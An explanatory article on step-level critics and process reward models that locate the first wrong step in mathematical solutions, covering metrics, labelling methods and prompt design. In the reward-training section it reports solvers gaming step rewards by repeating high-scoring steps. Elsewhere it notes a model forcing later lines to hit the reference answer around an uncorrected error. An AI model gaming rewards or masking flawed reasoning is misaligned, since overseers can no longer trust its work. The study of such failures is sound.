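# Step-level critique models for mathematical and multi-step reasoning

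## What a step-level critic does

A step-level critic is a language model that reads a worked solution, finds the first wrong step and explains the error in words. The solution usually comes from another language model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering a mathematical or scientific question. Anyone who wants to rely on the answer needs a way to tell whether those steps are correct.

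The wider motive is to help people judge work that is too long or too hard for them to check unaided, an increasingly common problem that AI researchers call scalable oversight. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) proposed that a model should write the criticisms and a person should judge them, because confirming a bug that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) hired annotators, most with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, to mark olympiad-level solutions step by step. Each solution took an average of 90 minutes to grade and another 63 to review.

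### The task

A step is one numbered unit of a written solution, usually a sentence or short paragraph, that a reader can judge on its own given what precedes it. The first erroneous step is the earliest step that is false or does not follow from what precedes it. The critic writes a critique, which consists of a verdict on the solution, a location and a reason.

A step-level critic receives a problem P and steps s₁, …, sₙ. It returns the index i of the first erroneous step and a reason, or reports that there is no error. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a widely used test of this ability, counts steps from 0 and uses −1 for "no error", so its step indices are one lower than those here. It scores only the index, although the reason distinguishes a critic from a process reward model, which gives each step a number and no explanation.

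Researchers differ somewhat on what makes a step wrong. Zheng and colleagues include miscalculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts, and missing justifications that affect the solution's validity. Pandit and colleagues are stricter and fail a step that invokes a theorem unless the theorem's conditions hold and the step applies it correctly. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), a study of physics solutions, counts only false claims. Under its rules, omitting a proof is not in itself an error, and neither is abandoning an approach, although a false statement made along the way is. A solution with a gap can therefore be labeled flawed in one dataset and correct in another, so a critic's score depends partly on which convention its evaluators chose.

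### A worked example

A problem asks for the largest real solution of √(x + 7) = x − 5. A solver writes:

1. Square both sides: x + 7 = x² − 10x + 25.
2. Collect terms: x² − 11x + 18 = 0.
3. Factor: (x − 2)(x − 9) = 0, so x = 2 or x = 9.
4. Both values satisfy the original equation, because squaring preserves equality.
5. The larger value is 9, so the answer is 9.

The answer is right, but step 4 is false. Substituting x = 2 into the original equation gives √9 = 3 on the left and 2 − 5 = −3 on the right. Squaring preserves equality, but a² = b² also holds when a = −b, which is how squaring introduced the false solution x = 2.

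A good critique of this solution might read:

> The first error is at step 4. Squaring can introduce values that do not solve the original equation, and x = 2 is one of them because it gives 3 = −3. Only x = 9 is a solution, so the final answer is still correct.

A reader can confirm this with one substitution, without solving the problem. Compare a vague critique:

> The solution contains an error. The treatment of the roots lacks rigour, and squaring an equation needs more care.

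Nothing here is exactly untrue. But it gives no step and makes no claim that anyone could test, and the same two sentences would fit almost any solution with a square root in it, including the correct ones. A third critique points to the wrong place:

> The first error is at step 1. Squaring both sides is invalid because it can introduce false solutions.

This critique identifies the relevant mathematical fact but misapplies it. In step 1, the solver claims only that any solution of the original equation also satisfies the squared one, which is true. A solver who squares and then tests both candidates has done nothing wrong. The complaint about step 1 is a false flag, a reported error that is not an error. A solver who acted on it would rewrite a sound step and might leave the unsound one unchanged. All three critiques correctly conclude that the solution is flawed, so a test that compares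 only verdicts would score them equally.

### Why the first error is the target

In step 5 of the example, nine is larger than two and 9 is the right answer, but the step rests on the false claim in step 4. Whether to call it wrong is a matter of convention. Pandit and colleagues would mark it incorrect because they fail every step that builds on an earlier mistake, while an examiner who gives credit for sound working after a slip would pass it. Zheng and colleagues describe a solver who finds x = 2 when x should be 3, then does correct algebra with the wrong value. Stopping at the first error avoids the need to judge such cases.

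Identifying only the first mistake also saves work. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) observed in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that when there is no answer to compare against, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to finding its first mistake. Locating that mistake therefore adds no work for the labeller, who can stop reading there. Anyone who later checks the critique has only one step to examine, in light of the steps before it.

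People agree almost perfectly about where the first error lies in very simple material, but they agree less closely on harder material. Zheng and colleagues used annotators with doctoral-level mathematics and showed them reference solutions, but still discarded about 30% of the solutions they were labelling, mainly because no three of the five annotators agreed on the result. Yeadon and colleagues compared labels from physicists with labels from a debate between two language models. When both sets of labels named a step, they matched 51% of the time, compared with 15% by chance, and adjacent steps were often both defensible choices.

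The first error is not necessarily the one that matters. Yeadon and colleagues chose to have the critic report the first error rather than the step most responsible for the outcome, because judging responsibility would have added a second, less reliable decision. A critic can therefore do its job perfectly by reporting a harmless slip at step 2 of a proof that fails because of a gap at step 9.

### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

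The easiest way to check a solution is to compare its final answer with a known one. The square-root solution passes this check despite its false step. If the problem had asked for the smallest solution, the same step would have led to the answer 2, and the solution would have failed. The same bad reasoning can therefore pass or fail depending on what the problem asks.

Zheng and colleagues measured how often this happens in solutions by open models of the Qwen and Llama families, all from 2024 or earlier. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share containing a wrong step rose with difficulty:

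| Problem set | Level | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 3.5% |
| MATH | Competition | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 51.8% |

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes an analysis by Mahdavi and colleagues of 455 problems from the shortlist of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Among solutions with a correct final answer, only 12.5% of those from OpenAI's o1 and 14.3% of those from its o3-mini were fully correct. None of those from o1-mini, DeepSeek R1 or Gemini 2.0 were fully correct.

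Newer models do better. Yeadon and colleagues collected solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step. In 22 of those, the error did not undermine the answer. The solver repaired it, made it in an abandoned branch or a side remark, or was asked for a result that it did not affect. The other two lacked a valid argument for their answer. One question asked how many eigenvalues of a physical system lie below 14. The model wrongly inferred that two of them were equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right. For current models on short-answer questions, then, a correct answer is better evidence of a sound argument than the older figures suggest. The comparison is loose because the subject differs and Yeadon and colleagues do not count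 omitted justification as an error.

Their data also show that final-answer checking can score well while missing this whole class of error. A rule that flags a solution exactly when its final answer is wrong would pass all 130 clean solutions and catch 83 of the 107 flawed ones, for an average of 89% across the two groups. It would miss all 24 flawed solutions that reach the correct answer.

Checking the final answer does not work for proofs. Every attempt to prove that √2 is irrational ends with the same conclusion, so its value lies entirely in the steps. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one of two reasons why training on final answers is not enough for mathematical reasoning. The other is that correct answers do not guarantee correct reasoning. The paper also reports that models trained this way often declare a proof valid when it has obvious logical flaws.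 Software can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but most mathematics is written in ordinary prose.

### Acceptance rate, catch rate and balanced F1

A critic can reject a correct solution or pass a flawed one, so measuring it takes two numbers. The acceptance rate is the share of correct solutions it passes, and the catch rate is the share of flawed solutions it flags. Both terms also apply to single steps.

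Reporting the plain average of the two can flatter a lopsided critic. Suppose one passes 95% of correct steps and catches 39% of false ones. The average is 67%, which sounds serviceable for a critic that misses three errors in five. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean instead:

balanced F1 = 2 × acceptance rate × catch rate ÷ (acceptance rate + catch rate)

Here the balanced F1 is 2 × 95 × 39 ÷ 134, or about 55%. A critic that passes everything averages 50% and has a balanced F1 of zero, while one that guesses at random gets 50% on both. Lopsided results are common. Pandit and colleagues measured almost the same rates for Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model from 2025, which accepted 98% of clean solutions and caught 38% of flawed ones, for an average of 68% and a balanced F1 of 55%. A small DeepSeek model in the study by Yeadon and colleagues had the opposite fault. It flagged nearly everything, so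 it caught 97% of flawed solutions but accepted just 8% of clean ones, and its balanced F1 works out to about 14%.

Three cautions apply when reading published figures. First, papers often call the acceptance rate the true positive rate and the catch rate the true negative rate, as Pandit and colleagues do, but others treat an error as the "positive" finding, which swaps the labels. Second, some tests count any flag on a flawed solution as a catch, whereas others require the critic to flag the right step. The difference can be large. In *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5 caught 94% of flawed solutions by the first standard and 63% by the second. Third, the share of flags that are correct depends on how common errors are, although neither rate does. If the critic that accepts 95% of correct solutions and catches 39% of flawed ones checks 1,000 solutions, of which 100 are flawed, it will raise 39 correct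 flags and 45 false ones, so more than half of its flags will be wrong.

### Origins, 2022 to 2023

Critique-writing models began outside mathematics. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to point out flaws in summaries of short texts. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone.

The same year, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) brought step-level marking to mathematics. Annotators marked the first major mistake in solutions to grade-school problems. The paper then compared models trained on judgements of the steps with models trained on final answers alone. The two kinds got about equally many answers right, but among solutions with correct answers, the best model trained directly on final answers had a faulty step 12.4% of the time, against 3.8% for the best one trained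 on step judgements. The best system overall reached 3.4%, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier work. The estimates are noisy, since annotators often disagreed, but the gap is large. Uesato and colleagues cared about it for safety as well as teaching, because easy checks miss errors behind correct answers.

Lightman and colleagues scaled the idea up to competition problems and released PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions. A model trained on it gave scores without explaining them, but it was better at picking correct solutions out of a large pool than majority voting or a model trained on final answers.

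General models did poorly at first when prompted to find and describe the errors. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models review and revise their own answers without outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school math problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. Huang and colleagues attributed the drop to the models' inability to judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

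Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested error finding and error correction separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They asked five models to locate the first mistake in simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking shuffled objects, where untrained people hardly ever disagreed. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9%. When the researchers supplied the location, models could usually repair the solution, which suggests that their main weakness was in finding errors.

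Both findings describe GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and later models check proofs far better. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on olympiad proofs that human experts had graded, and the average of its acceptance and catch rates was 87.7%. The model had to judge only the proof as a whole, which is easier than identifying the wrong step, but an olympiad proof is much harder to check than an alphabetical list.

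## Choosing between a critic and a process reward model

A process reward model reads the same problem and steps as a critic but returns only numbers r₁, …, rₙ, one for each step. Each number is between 0 and 1 and usually represents the probability that the step is correct. Developers build these models from ordinary language models. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, replaced the next-word prediction layer with one that outputs a number. Lightman and colleagues kept the original layer and trained the model to predict a label after each step, so the score is the probability of the label "positive". The model in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) also works this way.

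A threshold turns the scores into a verdict. Suppose a model gives the five steps of the square-root solution 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.35 and 0.90. With a threshold of 0.5, step 4 is the first to score below it and so counts as the first error. With a threshold of 0.3, the solution passes. A higher threshold flags more flawed solutions but also more correct ones, so users can set it according to whether missed errors or false alarms are worse for them.

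Process reward models are most often used to rank solutions. A solver model writes many solutions to one problem, the process reward model scores them, and the user keeps the best. Each solution needs a single score, usually the product of its step scores or the lowest of them. In the example, the product is 0.29 and the minimum is 0.35. The product penalises longer solutions. Twenty steps at 0.97 each multiply to 0.54, while four steps at 0.99 and one doubtful step at 0.60 multiply to 0.58. Lightman and colleagues still got their best results with the product. Their model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 competition problems, choosing from up to 1,860 candidates per problem.

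The scores can also serve as rewards in training, so that the solver earns credit after each step instead of only at the end. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li et al., 2023) used this method to raise the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, on the MATH competition problems from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% using a reward model that scored only whole solutions. However, the solver may learn to produce whatever scores well. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (He, Mu et al., 2025) describes solvers that collect extra reward by repeating the kinds of steps that score well. It also reports that interest in step rewards declined after DeepSeek R1, a 2025 reasoning model, succeeded with rewards for final answers alone.

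### What a person can check, and at what cost

A score of 0.35 for step 4 flags the step as suspect but doesn't explain why. The reader has to redo the step to learn whether the score reflects the false root or only unusual wording. A critic's reason may also be wrong, but in this example the reader can check it with one substitution.

Scores take much less computation to produce than written critiques. Lightman and colleagues' model scores every step in one pass over the solution, while a critic writes its analysis one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) collects several comparisons. In one, scoring 1,000 samples took 18.7 seconds, against 92.5 seconds for a model that wrote out its judgements. In another, the scoring model produced one token per judgement and the writing model about 900. Scores also separate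 solutions that a critic would leave tied. For example, two solutions that both pass may score 0.91 and 0.84.

### Human step labels

Training a process reward model requires solutions with a label on each step. The main source of human labels is PRM800K, from Lightman and colleagues, which has about 800,000 step labels on solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers collected 1,085,590 labels, then discarded those from quality-control items and unfinished work.

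Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were sound but made no progress. They saw the final answer but no reference solution, since one might have biased them towards a particular method. Before starting, they had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

For most of the project, labellers stopped at the first negative step in a solution. A model trained on such data has had few labelled examples of steps that follow an error, so the 0.90 for step 5 in the example means little. The researchers also preferred solutions that reached a wrong answer but scored highly under their current model, because each of these had to contain a step that the model scored wrongly. In smaller experiments, they estimated that this selection made the labels about 2.6 times as useful as labels on randomly chosen solutions. Because of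 this selection, only 14% of the solutions in PRM800K end correctly, although 73% of the steps are correct.

### Monte Carlo step labels

Human labelling at this scale is expensive, and Wang and colleagues replaced it with sampling. Their method gives a second language model, the completer, the problem and the solution up to step i, and has it finish the solution several times. The score of the step is then

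MC(i) = continuations that reach the known answer ÷ continuations sampled

A step's soft label is the fraction of its continuations that reach the correct answer. Its hard label is "good" if at least one continuation does and "bad" if none do. With eight continuations per step, Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions to grade-school and competition problems without human marking. The model they trained on hard labels ranked solutions well for its time. Choosing among 256 solutions by DeepSeek-67B, it reached 93.3% on the grade-school set GSM8K, compared with 88.2% for majority voting. Its lead was smaller on competition problems, where it scored 47.0% and majority voting scored 45.4%.

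The square-root example shows the weakness. After the false step 4, the completer has two candidates, 2 and 9, and must give the larger. Nearly every continuation will answer 9, which is correct. If all eight do, MC(4) = 8/8 and the step is labeled good under both kinds of label. If the problem were to find the smallest solution, the same step would get a low score. The formula measures the chance of reaching the correct answer from a given point. Zhang and colleagues point out that predicting future success is the job of a value model, whereas a process reward model is supposed to judge whether the current step is correct.

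The labels also err in the other direction. If a completer can finish a hard problem only 10% of the time from a correct step, all eight attempts will fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸), and the step gets a hard label of "bad". More samples reduce this error but make it more likely that a wrong step is labelled "good". From a wrong step with a 5% chance of a lucky answer, at least one of eight continuations succeeds 34% of the time, and at least one of 64 succeeds 96% of the time. Wang and colleagues saw something like this when they checked 160 grade-school steps by hand. Hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and less accurate with more, which they attributed to false positives.

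A stronger completer does not necessarily produce better labels. Wang and colleagues got better labels from larger models, but those models mostly continued from the steps they were given, whereas a reasoning model goes back and repairs mistakes. *Athena* (2025) used a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek R1, and more than 98% of steps were labelled correct because the model usually reached the right answer even from a wrong step. The plain version of this method therefore becomes less informative as solvers get better at recovering from mistakes.

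Labeling the steps also takes a lot of computation. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *StepWiser*, needed about 14 days on eight A100 GPUs to label solutions to 40,000 problems, with 16 continuations per step. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a faster method called OmegaPRM, which finds the first error by binary search. It samples continuations from the middle of the solution, then searches the later half if any of them succeeds and the earlier half if none does. A 16-step solution takes about four rounds of sampling instead of 16. However, the search has the same weakness as the labels and would not flag step 4.

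### How much the label noise matters

Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources. They measured how well each version found the first error in ProcessBench solutions and how often it picked a correct answer from eight candidates.

| Source of step labels | Solutions | Balanced F1, finding the first error | Accuracy, best of eight |
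|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9% | 64.3% |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen data | 860,000 | 40.1% | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 46.5% | 65.3% |
| Humans, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5% | 64.9% |

Human labels produced the best error finder from the smallest dataset, even on olympiad problems that PRM800K does not cover. PRM800K contains different solutions from the other datasets, so the fairest comparison is between the two middle rows, where only the labels differ. There, labels from the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, beat Monte Carlo labels by about six points. The advantage came from the harder problems, while Monte Carlo labels did better on grade-school problems, 74.0% to 60.9%.

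Ranking accuracy barely changed, and none of the four models beat a majority vote among the eight answers, which scored 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues argue that ranking tests don't reveal the fault because they reward a correct final answer however the solver reached it. They then looked only at solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, like the square-root example. The model trained on Math-Shepherd labels found the error in 1.2% of 259 such solutions to olympiad problems, and the model trained on PRM800K found it in 28.2%. Several published process reward models also gave the final step their lowest score in more than 40% of solutions, which suggests that their scores largely reflected the answer.

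To fix this, Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the judge agreed on where the first error was. In their first test, this discarded about 60% of the data, and the model trained on the remainder did about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Their final 7-billion-parameter scorer, trained on a larger filtered set, detected 56.0% of the errors in those 259 solutions and had a balanced F1 of 73.5% on ProcessBench as a whole. They also varied how many of eight continuations had to succeed for a step to count as good, from one to seven. Results worsened as the threshold rose, so they recommend requiring only one.

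Reliable labels are still the central challenge for process reward models, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). Developers continue to use Monte Carlo labels, including outside mathematics. For *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), a study of models that write software tests, human reviewers checked 450 step labels and corrected 46. *ScalePRM* (2025) has a model check each step many times and combines the verdicts into a label, without using people or known answers. Another recent approach, mentioned in *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), takes step labels from formal verification tools.

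### Models that write before they score

Some models combine the two designs by writing an analysis of a step and then giving a score or verdict. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to whole solutions, and three projects in 2025 extended it to single steps.

GenPRM (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) writes an analysis of the step, then a short program to test it. It runs the program, reads the output and answers "Yes" or "No". The probability of "Yes" is the step's score. For step 4 of the example, one line of code substituting x = 2 would expose the error.

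Its training data began with Monte Carlo labels, but Zhao and colleagues changed the labeling rule. They divided the success rate after a step by the rate before it and called the step good if the ratio was at least 0.8. This rule catches a step that cuts the chance of success from 60% to 20%, which a hard label would call good. It does not catch step 4, where the chance is close to 100% both before and after. A second filter can catch such a step. A larger model, QwQ-32B, wrote analyses and test programs for every step, and the researchers dropped any solution where QwQ-32B's verdicts disagreed with the Monte Carlo labels. This removed about half the data and left 23,000 examples.

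On ProcessBench, the 7-billion-parameter GenPRM had a balanced F1 of 75.2%, or 80.5% when it judged each step eight times and averaged the scores. A version trained on the same labels without written reasoning got 60.0%. Most of the gain came from the written analysis, since GenPRM still reached 79.3% without writing or running code. But the Qwen team's filtered scorer, which produces no written reasoning, was less than two points behind a single GenPRM judgement. The comparison is rough because the Qwen scorer had about 15 times as many training examples and a different base model, but it suggests that plentiful clean labels can make up for much of what written reasoning adds.

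ThinkPRM needs far fewer labels. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) started from models that could already reason at length. These models checked solutions poorly when they were only prompted to do so. They often looped, ran out of space or solved the problem afresh, and changing a few words of the prompt could shift the score by three or four points. The researchers therefore had QwQ-32B-Preview check solutions from PRM800K, then trained the models on 1,000 of its written checks that agreed with the human label on every step and were not too long. These checks cover about 8,000 step labels, and training on them took hours on one processor.

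The resulting 14-billion-parameter model scored up to 8 points higher in balanced F1 on ProcessBench than a scorer built on the same base model and trained on all 712,000 usable labels. It also ranked solutions better outside mathematics, by 8 points in physics and 4.5 in programming, although the physics test had only 86 questions, so the gap there is about seven questions. The step labels still mattered. When Khalifa and colleagues instead selected checks by whether the final verdict matched the final answer, they got a worse model despite having nearly twice as many examples.

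StepWiser, a judge developed by Xiong and colleagues at Meta, writes an analysis of each step and ends with "Positive" or "Negative". They trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding each verdict that matched a Monte Carlo label. They also taught the solver to divide its work into fewer, more self-contained steps. The 7-billion-parameter judge scored 61.9% on ProcessBench, compared with 39.7% for a conventional scorer with the same labels. Under a slightly different labelling rule, they scored 60.5% and 35.7%, and a model trained by reinforcement learning without the written analysis scored 47.9%, about halfway between them. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the analysis added only two points, perhaps because such a small model has little reasoning ability.

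Xiong and colleagues also used the judge to check each step as the solver produced it, and the solver retried rejected steps up to five times. Average accuracy on two problem sets rose from 57.4% to 63.2%. The conventional scorer raised it to 61.5%, so the judge led by only 1.7 points in solving problems, compared with 22 points in finding errors.

Written reasoning also has drawbacks. Khalifa and colleagues found that ThinkPRM's scores cluster near 0 and 1, which makes them less useful for fine-grained ranking. The model is also more likely to reject later steps after it has judged one step incorrect. This does little harm when only the first error counts, unless the first step it rejected was actually correct.

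### Which to use

A fast score suffices when there are many candidates, when a wrong choice does little harm and when something else will check the result. ThinkPRM's written checks mostly run from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens per solution, so choosing one answer from 256 candidates would take roughly 256,000 to 1.3 million tokens. The small differences in ranking and search accuracy suggest that this extra computation often adds little on problems with short answers. A majority vote is worth trying first on these problems, since it needs no checker and beat most of the scorers that Zhang and colleagues tested. The source of a scorer's step labels also matters, because a scorer trained on unfiltered Monte Carlo labels can predict reasonably well which solution will reach the right answer but is poor at judging whether the reasoning is sound.

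Anyone who has to act on a verdict needs an explanation. A mathematician deciding whether to reject a proof needs a claim to test, and so does a solver model revising its work. When Zhao and colleagues gave GenPRM's written analyses to two solver models, average accuracy rose from 45.7% to 51.5% after three rounds of revision. It reached only 46.1% when the solvers critiqued their own work. The case for a critic is even stronger for proofs, because they have no final answer from which to compute Monte Carlo labels.

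A critic and a process reward model also work well in sequence. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* recommends filtering most candidates with a scorer that needs little compute and reserving the more compute-intensive model for uncertain, high-stakes or top-ranked cases. The top-ranked cases are worth checking because if one is flawed, the scorer has missed its error. The first filter should be lenient, since the critic cannot recover a correct solution that the scorer has discarded.

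## Setting up the check: steps, prompts and reference solutions

The square-root solution came with numbered steps, but most solutions do not. Before running a critic, a user has to divide the solution into steps, write the prompt, decide whether to supply a reference solution and define what counts as an error. These choices can change a critic's score by ten points or more.

### Cutting the text into steps

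Numbered steps let the critic identify where an error is. According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), which uses panels of models to evaluate reasoning, most researchers start a new step at every blank line.

Splitting a solution into steps at blank lines follows its layout more than its logic. Xiong and colleagues show a solution in which a small Qwen model put blank lines around its equations, so "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" became one step and the equation another. The first step contains no claim for a critic to judge, and the equation means little without it. The problem is worse with reasoning models, whose solutions mostly run to more than 150 such steps of about 30 tokens each. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) adds that scorers sometimes penalise valid steps only because the split falls at an awkward point.

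Locating an error by step is less useful when steps are long. If step 3 is a paragraph containing a substitution, an inequality and a limit, a reader who learns that it is wrong still has to search the whole paragraph. Pandit and colleagues removed solutions with a few long, dense steps from Hard2Verify, so its scores don't show how well critics perform on such solutions.

Splitting errors can also go unnoticed. In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), the models were told to put each step on its own line, but the splitting program looked for blank lines. If a model followed the instruction literally, the program treated its whole answer as one step. Exclusion rates under this rule ranged from 0% to 14% across four models. The program also allowed at most eight steps, so the eighth step of a longer solution contained everything that remained.

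One remedy is to have a language model split the solution into steps again. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues removed all line breaks and asked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to insert new ones without changing the text. It altered the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and they dropped any solution whose final answer changed. For long solutions, *Reasoning Jury* instead cuts at a blank line only if the text before it ends with a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. It doesn't use a model because the cuts would vary from run to run and the model may reword the text. The rule keeps "we have:" in the same step as its equation, but it also joins an equation with no full stop after it to the next paragraph.

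Xiong and colleagues trained the solver to divide its own solutions into steps. Each step had to serve one purpose, and a new one had to begin when the work changed phase, such as from solving to checking. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average number of steps fell from 9.6 to 6.0 with no loss of accuracy. Judges trained by reinforcement learning on solutions divided this way were also better at finding errors. Their ProcessBench scores rose from 32.4% to 36.1% under one labelling rule and from 31.0% to 36.2% under another. Conventional scorers did not improve. Because ProcessBench solutions are already divided into steps, these results measure only the effect of better step division in the training data, not in the solutions being judged.

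A user who controls the solver can ask it to number its steps. Otherwise, it is worth checking that the steps, when joined, reproduce the original text exactly.

### Asking for the first error or for a verdict on every step

The user can ask for the number of the first wrong step, or for a verdict on every step and take the first one marked wrong. Pandit and colleagues compared the two prompts with 23 models from 2025 or earlier on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems. Asking for a verdict on every step raised balanced F1 for 12 models and lowered it for 11.

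| Model | Balanced F1, first error only | Balanced F1, every step | Change in acceptance rate | Change in catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 62.8% | 52% to 81% | 52% to 51% |
| GPT-5 | 69.7% | 75.7% | 79% to 86% | 63% to 68% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 45.2% | 33.6% | 88% to 98% | 30% to 20% |

The last two columns follow arithmetically from the averages that Pandit and colleagues published. A catch here means naming the right step.

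Pandit and colleagues suggest that judging every step makes a model inspect each one more closely, which helps strong models and can hurt less capable ones. The separate rates complicate this explanation, because all three models accepted more correct solutions when they had to judge every step. This accounts for Gemini 2.5 Pro's whole gain, since it raised far fewer false flags but located no more errors than before. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, was already too lenient and became more so. Pandit and colleagues advise testing both prompts on the model that will serve as the critic. Based on these results, judging every step seems most promising for a critic that raises too many false flags.

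A critic that covers every step in one response may say very little about each. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCritic*, found this problem with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, so they gave it the whole solution but asked about one step at a time. Xiong and colleagues also asked about each step separately, but showed their judge only the problem, the earlier steps and the step in question. Both methods need one request per step instead of one per solution.

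Even with separate requests, many of Qwen's critiques followed the step's own logic and repeated its calculation. Yang and colleagues therefore sent a second request for each step, asking the model to check the step by another method or look for flaws in the first critique. In the data they kept, the second critique reversed a mistaken approval for 565 of the 4,100 wrong steps. They kept only solutions whose final verdicts matched human labels, so this count doesn't show how often a second critique helps in general.

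Critics sometimes continue past the first error even when instructed to stop there. In Yang and colleagues' work, a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek R1 frequently continued to the end and worked out the correct answer. If the critique goes back to the solver, the solver may copy that answer instead of repairing its reasoning. Discarding everything after the first reported error removes most of this risk.

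### Supplying a reference solution

A critic with no reference solution may approve steps it does not understand. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this "rubber-stamping" in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*. To reduce it in their training data, they had the critic study a correct solution for its key ideas and likely pitfalls before checking the solution under review. Some critiques still approved every intermediate step, then rejected the last step because its answer differed from the reference.

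In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) tested how much a reference solution helps models find the first wrong step in an incorrect solution. They gave six models from 2024 either no reference, the dataset's reference solution, or a corrected version of the student's own solution. Each model wrote its own corrected versions, using the reference and keeping as much of the student's method as possible. The table shows the share of first errors that four of the models found in 2,077 solutions to competition problems. Random guessing would find 9.5%.

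| Model | No reference | Reference solution | Corrected student solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 24.1% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 42.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |

Even with a reference, every model missed at least half of the errors. On 1,002 grade-school solutions, the reference improved five of the six models by 7 to 12 points. The corrected version added another 12 points for Llama 3 70B but almost nothing for GPT-4o or LearnLM. Every solution was wrong, so the results do not show whether references cause more or fewer false flags.

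One of their examples shows why a reference solution can be hard to use. A space station has 72 rooms in three identical cylinders, each with 12 bedrooms, 7 bathrooms and some kitchens, and the question asks for the total number of kitchens. The reference divides 72 by 3, subtracts 19 to get 5 kitchens per cylinder and multiplies by 3 to get 15. The student calls the number of kitchens per cylinder x, solves 57 + 3x = 72 correctly and then gives 5 as the total. The steps of the two solutions barely correspond, so comparing them reveals little until the end. The corrected version of the student's solution keeps the same algebra until the last step, where it multiplies 5 by 3, so the first difference between it and the original marks the error.

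The remedy depends on a good correction. Qwen2.5-72B-Math often left the student's error in place and forced the later steps to reach the reference answer. In one problem, a student wrote 2(x + 5) = 35 where the correct equation was x + 5 = 2 × 35. The model changed this to x + 5 = 35/2, which is equivalent to the student's version, then altered the later lines to get the right answer, x = 65. It could solve the same problem correctly on its own. Srivatsa and colleagues checked 90 corrections by hand and found that most models got over 93% right, while Qwen2.5-72B-Math got about 70%. A correction that matches the reference answer may therefore still be unsound.

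### Valid methods that differ from the reference

A critic with a reference may also reject a correct solution because it uses a different method. Suppose the reference for the square-root problem squares both sides, as the example did. Another solver sets u = √(x + 7), so x = u² − 7 and the equation becomes u = u² − 12. This gives u = 4 or u = −3. A square root cannot be negative, so u = 4 and x = 9. The solution is valid, but none of its intermediate equations appear in the reference. A marking scheme that awards points for the factors (x − 2)(x − 9) would not give it those points.

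In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) instruct their automatic checker of university-level proofs to use the reference solution as a guide to how much justification is enough, not as the only acceptable method. If the problem has a definite final answer, the proof must match it, but the checker may not penalise different lemmas, a different order or a correct shortcut unless the problem forbids them.

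Critics can be too strict even without a reference solution. VerifierBench, the part of AdvancedMathBench that tests critics, provides no reference solutions. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 95 valid proofs, and Kong and colleagues attributed 94 of these rejections to overly strict marking. The model often treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless notation as errors. The instructions therefore need to specify both what counts as an error and what does not.

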